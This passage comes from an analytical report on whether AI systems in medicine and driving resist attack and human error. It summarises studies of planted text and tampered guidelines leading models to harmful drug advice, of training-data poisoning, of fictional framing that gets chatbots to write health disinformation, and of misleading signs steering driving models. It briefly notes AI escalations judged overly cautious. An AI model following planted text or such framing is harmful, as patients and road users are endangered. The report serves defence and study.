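All six refusals came from Claude-3-haiku, which rejected thalidomide every time. The researchers then tried a refined attack on larger models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It succeeded in all five runs with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With so few runs, four successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

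The refined attack relies on malicious code in the patient's browser that alters messages before they reach the model. Anyone with that access could probably rewrite the model's reply instead, which no safeguard inside the model could prevent. The study is good evidence that models follow planted text, but weaker evidence that this route adds a new danger. Text planted in a document that many patients' systems use is more worrying, because the attacker doesn't need access to anyone's device.

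### False details and tampered guidelines

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, have run several tests of this second kind. In one, published in *Communications Medicine*, Omar, Sorin and Collins gave models 300 short clinical cases, each with one invented detail. The models elaborated on that detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A cautionary instruction cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%.

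Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5. It accepted the false detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o, but one cautionary instruction reduced that to 7.67%, a much larger drop than GPT-4o's. These results give developers a reason to build the warning into medical products instead of leaving it to each hospital. The warning would be useful even without deliberate attacks, because a clerk's copying error can also put a false detail in a record.

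A much larger test, published in The Lancet Digital Health, covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts that all contained fabricated medical information, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the same study as covering nine models and more than a million prompts, without explaining the difference. *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral among the model families tested. GPT-4o was the least susceptible to the false information. Models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones.

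Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that models accepted false statements more often in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. The study did not measure whether errors like this affect anyone's health.

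An AI system that looks things up also has to decide which source to trust. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 cases each and asked them to choose between a real guideline excerpt and a tampered copy. The models chose the tampered copy in 40.6% of the 10,500 choices, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. If the tampering had removed a drug warning or allergy information, changed a dose or hidden a reason not to give the drug, they chose it 56% of the time. (The numbers of cases the paper gives for each type of tampering add up to more than 10,500, so the 56% is approximate.)

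The models picked the first excerpt 73% of the time, so many of these errors had little to do with clever deception. They were right in 82% of cases when the real guideline came first and in 37% when the tampered one did. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, they described the two excerpts as equivalent. Ordinary software could probably prevent many of these errors by comparing the documents line by line with a trusted copy.

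### Asking several models

A hospital might hope that several models together would catch errors that a single model would miss. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested two systems in which AI agents discuss a case before answering. They added misleading passages to 591 medical exam questions, using eight types of attack, and measured how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted.

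With Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, and in 26.8% and 21.7% against the two teams. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded in 52.2% against the single model and 60.9% against a team. Second opinions help when people or models make different mistakes, but here every agent read the same planted text. Most agents in the Llama teams agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and almost two-thirds of records with one.

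Sakib and colleagues also compared defences. The table gives the attack's success rate against one of the two team systems:

| Defence | Team using Qwen | Team using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Best existing filter | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking judgements against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The warning did not help the Llama team, so the encouraging GPT-5 result may not carry over to other models. It also may not carry over to text that argues for a conclusion. Existing defences could stop passages that gave the model a command, but even the best defence let a forged note about expert consensus succeed in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

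When the researchers separately asked models that had followed a planted passage whether the patient's findings supported it, the models rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. The defence in the last row of the table builds on this result. It separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. It then checks each judgement against the findings alone, deletes those that fail, and has the system decide again. Accuracy on questions without an attack changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

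This is the most promising defence in these studies, but it depends on the findings being true, so it would probably be less effective against an invented test result, like those in Mount Sinai's 300 cases. It was also less effective when the models wrote free-text recommendations, cutting harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%.

Those free-text cases come from *MPIB*, a set of tests that Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built to measure separately how often attacks succeed and how often they would seriously hurt a patient. Across 13 models, they found that the two rates could differ substantially, and that a defence that reduced successful attacks did not always reduce seriously harmful ones. A developer who reports only how many attacks a product blocks could therefore be blocking mostly the milder ones.

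Even a 4% success rate may be too high. If a hospital's system consults a tampered guideline for 10,000 patients, a 4% rate means 400 wrong recommendations. And an attacker who can try different wordings on the same case needs only one to work.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before the product exists. Developers train language models largely on internet text, which they can't fully check, so an attacker can plant false text that may cause a shared defect.

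*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 study in Nature Medicine by Alber, Yang and colleagues, measured how little false text an attacker would need to corrupt a medical model. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, or one part in 100,000. The model's scores on standard language tests didn't change, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have no warning. The review describes the attack as cheap and technically simple.

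Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful output, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. For every 100 harmful answers, it would miss about eight and raise about 21 false alarms. False alarms could be a much bigger problem in a clinic, where harmful answers should be rare. If half of the answers in the researchers' test were harmful, but only one in 1,000 is harmful in the clinic, the same screen would raise about 230 false alarms for each harmful answer it caught. Unlike a warning in the prompt, though, the screen doesn't rely on the poisoned model to check its own output.

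### When the user wants the false answer

The user is a victim in all these attacks, but a user may also set out to produce false medical claims that will mislead other people. Some models are much better than others at resisting this. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six public chatbots in November 2025. ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5) produced none. Grok complied 54 times, Gemini 58, Copilot 60 and Meta AI 66.

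With no failures in 90 requests, the true failure rate for similar requests is probably below about 3%, so safeguards inside a model can work well. But Gemini refused all 30 plain requests and complied with 58 of the 60 that used a character or a fictional setting, which suggests that its safeguards responded more to the phrasing than to the false claim. Copilot refused every plain request in a 2023 test but complied with nearly half of them in 2025, so a safeguard that passes a test can get worse with a later update.

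A model can be good at refusing openly harmful requests, such as one for an article blaming vaccines for autism, and still be easy to deceive with a forged guideline that hides the user's purpose. Medical skill doesn't guarantee resistance to misuse either. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two best models at diagnosis and at analysing records, yet all the models tested were substantially vulnerable to requests for disinformation.

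### Misleading signs on the road

Early attacks on driving systems targeted what the car's software perceives. In an experiment from the late 2010s, stickers on a stop sign led an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Newer research systems use vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. Because these models can read, words in the street may affect their decisions the way a planted note affects a medical model.

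In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether misleading signs, digitally added to street images, could control DriveLM, a research system for automated driving. When DriveLM ran on GPT-4o, it gave the attacker's intended command in 82% of new images with a sign and 2% without one. The signs made much less difference when it ran on InternVL, an open model, where the figures were 51% and 33%.

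*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) also used edited street scenes. An unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and, in another scene, drove on despite a genuine road closure sign. A defence that judged whether text was relevant prevented the wrong turn. A car can't simply ignore all writing, because it would then drive into closed roads, as Waymo's taxis did without any attacker. In digital tests for *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which concerns wearable devices, misleading text worked best when a model had to make a judgement or give guidance, such as directions to an exit.

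There is less evidence from physical tests. Burbano and colleagues placed printed signs near a small robot vehicle while another robot blocked its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5% when it stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL did so in 54% and 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. In one example, GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

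These figures count the commands the model gave. A full-size car might still brake if a separate system detected the obstacle with other sensors, and none of these studies tested a commercial driverless car.

### From the laboratory to real injuries

The experiments used simulated patients, exam questions, old hospital notes, edited images and a small robot, so they show that the weakness exists but not how often anyone exploits it or whether anyone has been hurt. At least one similar flaw reached a widely used product, Microsoft's office assistant, before Microsoft patched it. Most of the commercial models in these studies are at least a year old. Newer ones may resist misuse better, or they may do worse, as GPT-5 did with false details.

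A lack of confirmed attacks in incident records would be limited evidence that attacks have caused no injuries, because attacks can be hard to recognise. A patient who receives the wrong drug because of a planted note looks like the victim of an ordinary prescribing error unless the hospital has kept the text that the model read. A misleading road sign may be gone before investigators arrive. If investigators recognised one attack in 20, a record with no confirmed attacks would still be consistent with as many as 60 attacks. It would also be little help in predicting future injuries, since systems may have more authority by then.

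Total injuries are more informative, because they include harm from every cause. Waymo's taxis have had 82% fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, and that count includes any crashes attackers caused. Attacks therefore can't have made these taxis more dangerous than human drivers so far, although a single coordinated attack on the whole fleet could change that quickly. Medical AI has no comparable count of injuries per million decisions, so nobody can put a similar upper limit on the harm attacks have caused there.

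A manipulated answer also causes harm only if it leads to an action, either by the system itself or by someone the answer persuades. In one scenario from the JAMA Network Open study, a chatbot recommends thalidomide, which is an appalling mistake, but the patient still needs a prescriber and a pharmacist to agree. In another, the chatbot recommends ginseng to someone with blood in their stool. It needs to persuade only the patient, who can buy ginseng in a shop and put off seeing a doctor. The study rates the ginseng recommendation as less harmful, but it may be more likely to lead to an injury.

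The same reasoning shows how much the model's own resistance helps. If planted text reaches 1,000 cases and the model follows it in 27% of them, a system that acts alone takes 270 wrong actions. A better defence might reduce that to 40. A reviewer who stops half the wrong actions would reduce the 270 to 135, or the 40 to 20. If the system cannot order the drug the attacker wants, it places no wrong orders with either defence.

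### Testing systems as people use them

The most useful medical test would attack a complete product, including its filters, permissions and staff, and count what reaches the pharmacy or the patient. Security researchers have already tested Doctronic, the Utah renewal service, from outside. A hospital could go further by running a copy of its own system with fictitious patients and letting independent testers plant false notes, results and guidelines in it. Clinicians who had agreed to take part would handle the cases as usual, without knowing which were false. The hospital could then measure how often the model followed the planted text, how often the software blocked the action and how often a clinician caught it.

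The testers should know how the defences work and be free to try again after a failure, as a real attacker would. They would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they tried. Copilot's decline between 2023 and 2025 is a good reason to repeat the tests after every major update.

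An independent laboratory could test production driverless cars on a closed track with both misleading and genuine signs, and record where the cars go. It should also fail cars that ignore genuine closure signs, or companies could pass by making their cars ignore signs altogether. After real incidents, hospitals and car companies would need to give investigators the exact text or images that the model received. Without these, investigators often can't tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

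## Whether human review catches the errors that matter

When an AI system might be wrong or under attack, the usual promise is that a person will check its work. Utah's prescription services rely partly on this. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, classified 6,514 Reddit posts about medical AI and found that human oversight was the most common specific concern, at 31.6%. The protection human review gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, and there are good reasons to expect that share to fall as the system gets better.

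### Why a better machine is harder to check

The basic calculation is:

*errors that get through = errors the system makes × share the reviewer misses*

Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations a year about patients, and 100 of them are wrong. A new reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 30 get through. After months of mostly correct output, the same reviewer catches only 30%, so 70 get through. If the developer has meanwhile halved the program's errors to 50, 35 get through, and patients are still slightly worse off than at the start. They are better off only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of the 50 errors.

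One reason to expect such a fall is that rare errors are hard to watch for. A reviewer who checks 40 recommendations a day will see a wrong one every two or three days if one in 100 is wrong, but only about once a working year if one in 10,000 is. Few people can stay alert for something that happens once a year, and a long run of correct output gives them a fairly sensible reason to stop looking. The result is *automation bias*, which is over-reliance in a single decision. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information.

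Reviewers also get less time for each case. Hospitals often buy software to save time, and a manager will struggle to justify ten minutes of checking per case when the program is nearly always right.

Disagreeing with an AI takes more effort than agreeing, because the reviewer has to work out another answer and perhaps defend it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. Those are often the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. Some reviewers follow the AI even after reaching the right answer themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside AI estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that they classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's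 management to follow the estimate.

### Doctors who received planted errors

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from relying on wrong AI advice. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

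Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave average scores of 84.9% to doctors given sound advice and 73.3% to those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. The same team ran another trial in 2026, but it gave both groups planted errors to test a remedy, so it doesn't replicate the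 result.

In *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, ten readers from the English breast screening service read mammograms without AI, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. That fall is nearly as steep as the one in the invented example above, although the test included only 14 such cases.

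The tool's false alarms did much less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women the tool had flagged, up from 21% when they read the same images unaided. They looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, so readers may often have looked in the right place and dismissed what they saw.

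Reviewers can come to trust an AI system very quickly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but most wrong suggestions still led even these readers to a wrong rating.

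Other studies are more reassuring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors' accuracy held steady when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who received a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms. So doctors don't defer to machines in every setting, and may sometimes be more sceptical of software than of each other.

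None of these experiments can show how often reviewers miss errors in practice. In three of them, between 30% and 50% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Errors that frequent should make people suspicious, so reviewers may check a more reliable system less carefully. But participants in a simulation may also be less careful than they would be with real patients, because they know their mistakes won't harm anyone.

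### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the job without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this ability at four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

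In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, working with the software switched off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

The study is observational because nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or go without it. The clinics used the date to determine which patients had AI-assisted colonoscopies, but the main result compares one period with another, and anything else that changed between them could have affected it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and their workload rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger, though the researchers still found a decline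 after adjusting for age and sex.

With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before the clinics had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

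A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half with AI and half without. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving without the software, and the rest showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the study included 53 doctors and wasn't randomised either.

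Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven here. Doctors in both studies still did some colonoscopies without AI, so neither study shows what happens to people who always have it. A better test would randomly assign half the doctors to use AI for a year, then switch it off for everyone and compare the two groups.

### Two deaths and the division of blame

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

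Bus & Motorcoach News reported that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. Becker and colleagues allow about 10 seconds for a disengaged driver to refocus, so even an operator without a phone might have reacted too late.

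The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

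A Florida jury later assigned Tesla a percentage of the fault for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with the driver assistance system Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

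In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has to pay $42.6 million in compensation, about a third of the compensatory damages the jury assessed, and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

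Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues in Tesla's support that a jury that held the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing the maker. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief for Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

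The NTSB and the jury each put most of the blame on the driver, who wasn't watching, but also faulted the company. Neither driver is easy to excuse, but blaming them does little to prevent the next crash if most people are bad at watching a system that rarely fails. The maker can do more, for example by using a camera to check that the driver's eyes are on the road and slowing the car if they aren't. The law may not always encourage this. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that negligence requires someone who could have prevented the harm by taking more care. If users can't foresee AI errors, and the human mind is too limited to catch them, injured people may often go without compensation.

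### Reviewers who may not be free to disagree

A reviewer at a health insurer may notice an error and still have reasons to let it pass. The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group bought its maker, naviHealth, in 2020. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). A similar suit against another insurer, Humana, followed in December.

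The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override patients' own doctors and stop paying for care too early, and that it pressured employees to keep stays close to the program's prediction. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide and that medical directors decide based on Medicare's rules.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, ruling that federal Medicare law overrides them. Claims for breach of contract and bad faith could continue because UnitedHealth had told patients in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

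The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that the program has an error rate of 90%, which they base on the share of appealed denials that are overturned. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we know very little about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers departed from the program's prediction, and what happened to those who often did. If they almost never departed from it, or lost their jobs for doing so, UnitedHealth's human review would have been a formality.

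### When review works better

Supporters of human review reply that these failures come from poorly designed review processes. They argue that reviewers do better if they judge the case before seeing the system's output, can see how uncertain that output is, and have enough time. The evidence that these conditions help is uneven.

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that radiologists judge a mammogram before seeing the AI's recommendation, as the cheapest protection available (Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). But an experiment he led offers little support for this. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and in 33.9% when they had already made their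 own judgment (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*).

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also found no clear advantage. They asked 70 US doctors to diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an AI system's opinion. Overall scores were 82% for doctors who judged first and 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right, so deferring to it helped. The trial doesn't show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes.

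The study did reveal a flaw in the usual way of having doctors judge first. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system before it gave its opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's list then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, apparently because it was copying the doctor. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to hide the doctor's and the AI's answers from each other until both had answered. Recording the doctor's answer first would still be worthwhile, because the hospital could then see how often the AI led the doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one.

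The evidence for showing uncertainty is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the follow-up to the trial in Pakistan. In it, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was deliberately wrong in three of them. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light would be less useful if the other models shared the error or had read the same forged guideline.

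Pesapane's team tried heatmaps that show which parts of the image influenced the AI. With them, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often, and did so in 17.8% of cases when they saw the advice first. But every reader used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

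None of these studies varied how much time reviewers had. The Tempe crash suggests that a few seconds are too few for someone who has stopped paying attention. But plenty of time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, since the doctors in Pakistan missed some with an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A hospital could easily test the effect of time by randomly giving reviewers two minutes for some cases and ten for others.

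### Measuring what a reviewer adds

Counting the errors that a reviewer catches isn't enough, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 1% of correct ones, and that every objection takes effect:

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Program wrong in 5% | Program wrong in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 500 | 50 |
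| Errors the reviewer catches | 350 | 35 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 95 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 245 | about 115 |

The same reviewer halves the errors of the weaker program and more than doubles those of the better one. Review could still be worthwhile if the 35 errors it catches are deadly and the 100 it introduces are trivial, so the hospital has to weigh errors by the harm they would do. Human review may already be having a similar effect in diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's own answers averaged 87%, slightly higher than those of the doctors who worked with it. That difference could be chance, but the trial showed no sign that the doctors had improved on the AI.

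The hospital could use the same two tests as the benefits agency, comparing final decisions with and without the reviewer and planting errors among real cases. The planted errors must be rare enough that nobody expects them, and the hospital must withdraw any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient. A department with 15 reviewers could plant two errors a month for each, or 30 in total. If the reviewers typically catch 70% of errors, they will usually find between 16 and 26 of the 30. If they typically catch 30%, they will usually find between 4 and 14, so a serious decline would show up within a month.

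The planted errors should range from trivial to life-threatening, and the hospital should report results separately for each level of severity. Suppose 24 of the 30 errors are trivial and six are life-threatening, and reviewers catch all the trivial ones but only one of the six. The overall catch rate would be 83%, even though five errors that could kill someone would have reached patients.

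## Whether limits on an AI system's authority contain the damage

Reviewers miss errors, but a hospital can limit the harm an unnoticed error can do by letting an AI system take only a short list of actions. It can start by having a person approve every action, give the system more freedom as good results come in, and keep the power to switch it off.

Limits on an AI system's authority mostly make its errors less severe, not less frequent. Suppose a program gets one prescription in 1,000 wrong. If it can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, for up to 90 days, a typical error is three more months of a drug that the patient should have stopped taking. If it can choose any drug and dose, its errors could include fatal first doses, even at the same error rate.

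A driverless car's operating domain works in much the same way. Software can easily keep a taxi off freeways, because a map shows where they are. Keeping it out of closed lanes is harder, because the car has to recognise that a lane is closed, and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to. A limit is generally dependable when a simple check can enforce it, and much less so when the AI has to judge whether it has reached the limit. Utah's trial of Doctronic, which opened to patients in January 2026, relies on both kinds of limit.

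### What the Utah system may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The agreement lists roughly 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Doctronic's AI may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The list also excludes injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

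For a patient who takes four listed drugs, the system can therefore issue at most 12 orders (four drugs times three lengths). Otherwise it can only turn down the request or pass it to a doctor.

Patients first prove their identity and photograph a prescription label or pill bottle. The software compares the details with Surescripts, a national prescription database, and sends the case to a doctor if the database shows a newer dose or schedule. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and whether the drug is working. It must send the case to a doctor if the case falls outside clinical guidelines, the information conflicts or the answers suggest a complication.

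Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. Every renewal a pharmacist receives is marked as coming from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Ordinary software can enforce the drug list and the identity check, but the AI itself judges whether a case is too complex.

### How the stages of review work

The agreement sets out three stages:

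| Stage | Cases covered | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later cases | 5–10% of renewals each month |

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move to stage two. The office changed the original agreement, which counted 250 patients in total. Medical Economics (2026) gave a different account in January, reporting that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class.

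Accounts also differ on stage two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 cases, so the 10% figure fits stage three. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that the AI was prescribing without a doctor's oversight, but at that point a physician had to approve every renewal.

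The change to 250 per group was an improvement. Under the original rule, physicians would have seen little more than one patient per drug on average. They might have checked 200 renewals of blood pressure tablets and none of an anticoagulant, which prevents clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The AI would then have started renewing both without prior approval.

Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that such errors probably affect fewer than 1.2% of cases. In stage three, if a faulty update harmed 20 patients in a month, a 5% sample would have a 36% chance of including none of them, and a 10% sample would have a 12% chance.

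### What the first results show

Most of the published figures come from Doctronic:

| Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases | Doctronic, first five months |
| First reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations | Doctronic's physicians |
| At least one of two reviewers agreed with 97% | Doctronic's physicians |
| Reviewers judged 31% of escalations overly cautious | Doctronic's physicians |
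| 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600 | Doctronic's reports to the state, January to September |

The first four rows are from results published in May, which Fierce Healthcare summarised. Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and escalated 28. The first physician wanted more information on six or seven of the 72, but a second physician usually sided with the AI, leaving about two renewals that neither physician supported. About nine of the 28 escalations were unnecessary.

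The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the renewals that the first approved, and had doubts about 5% of them, both would have supported only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. The physicians were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, which creates a risk of automation bias.

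Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help the nine patients in 100 who didn't need a doctor. But if a looser setting also approved a renewal for one of the 19 who did need one, unsupported renewals would rise from about two in 100 to three.

Doctronic seems to have a financial reason to escalate less, although the state's FAQ page says companies gain nothing by doing so. According to Medical Economics, a patient whom the AI turns down can get a free video visit, so when the AI escalates, Doctronic provides a physician's time for free, while a renewal brings in $4. The state should therefore treat a looser escalation threshold as an increase in the AI's authority and require evidence for it.

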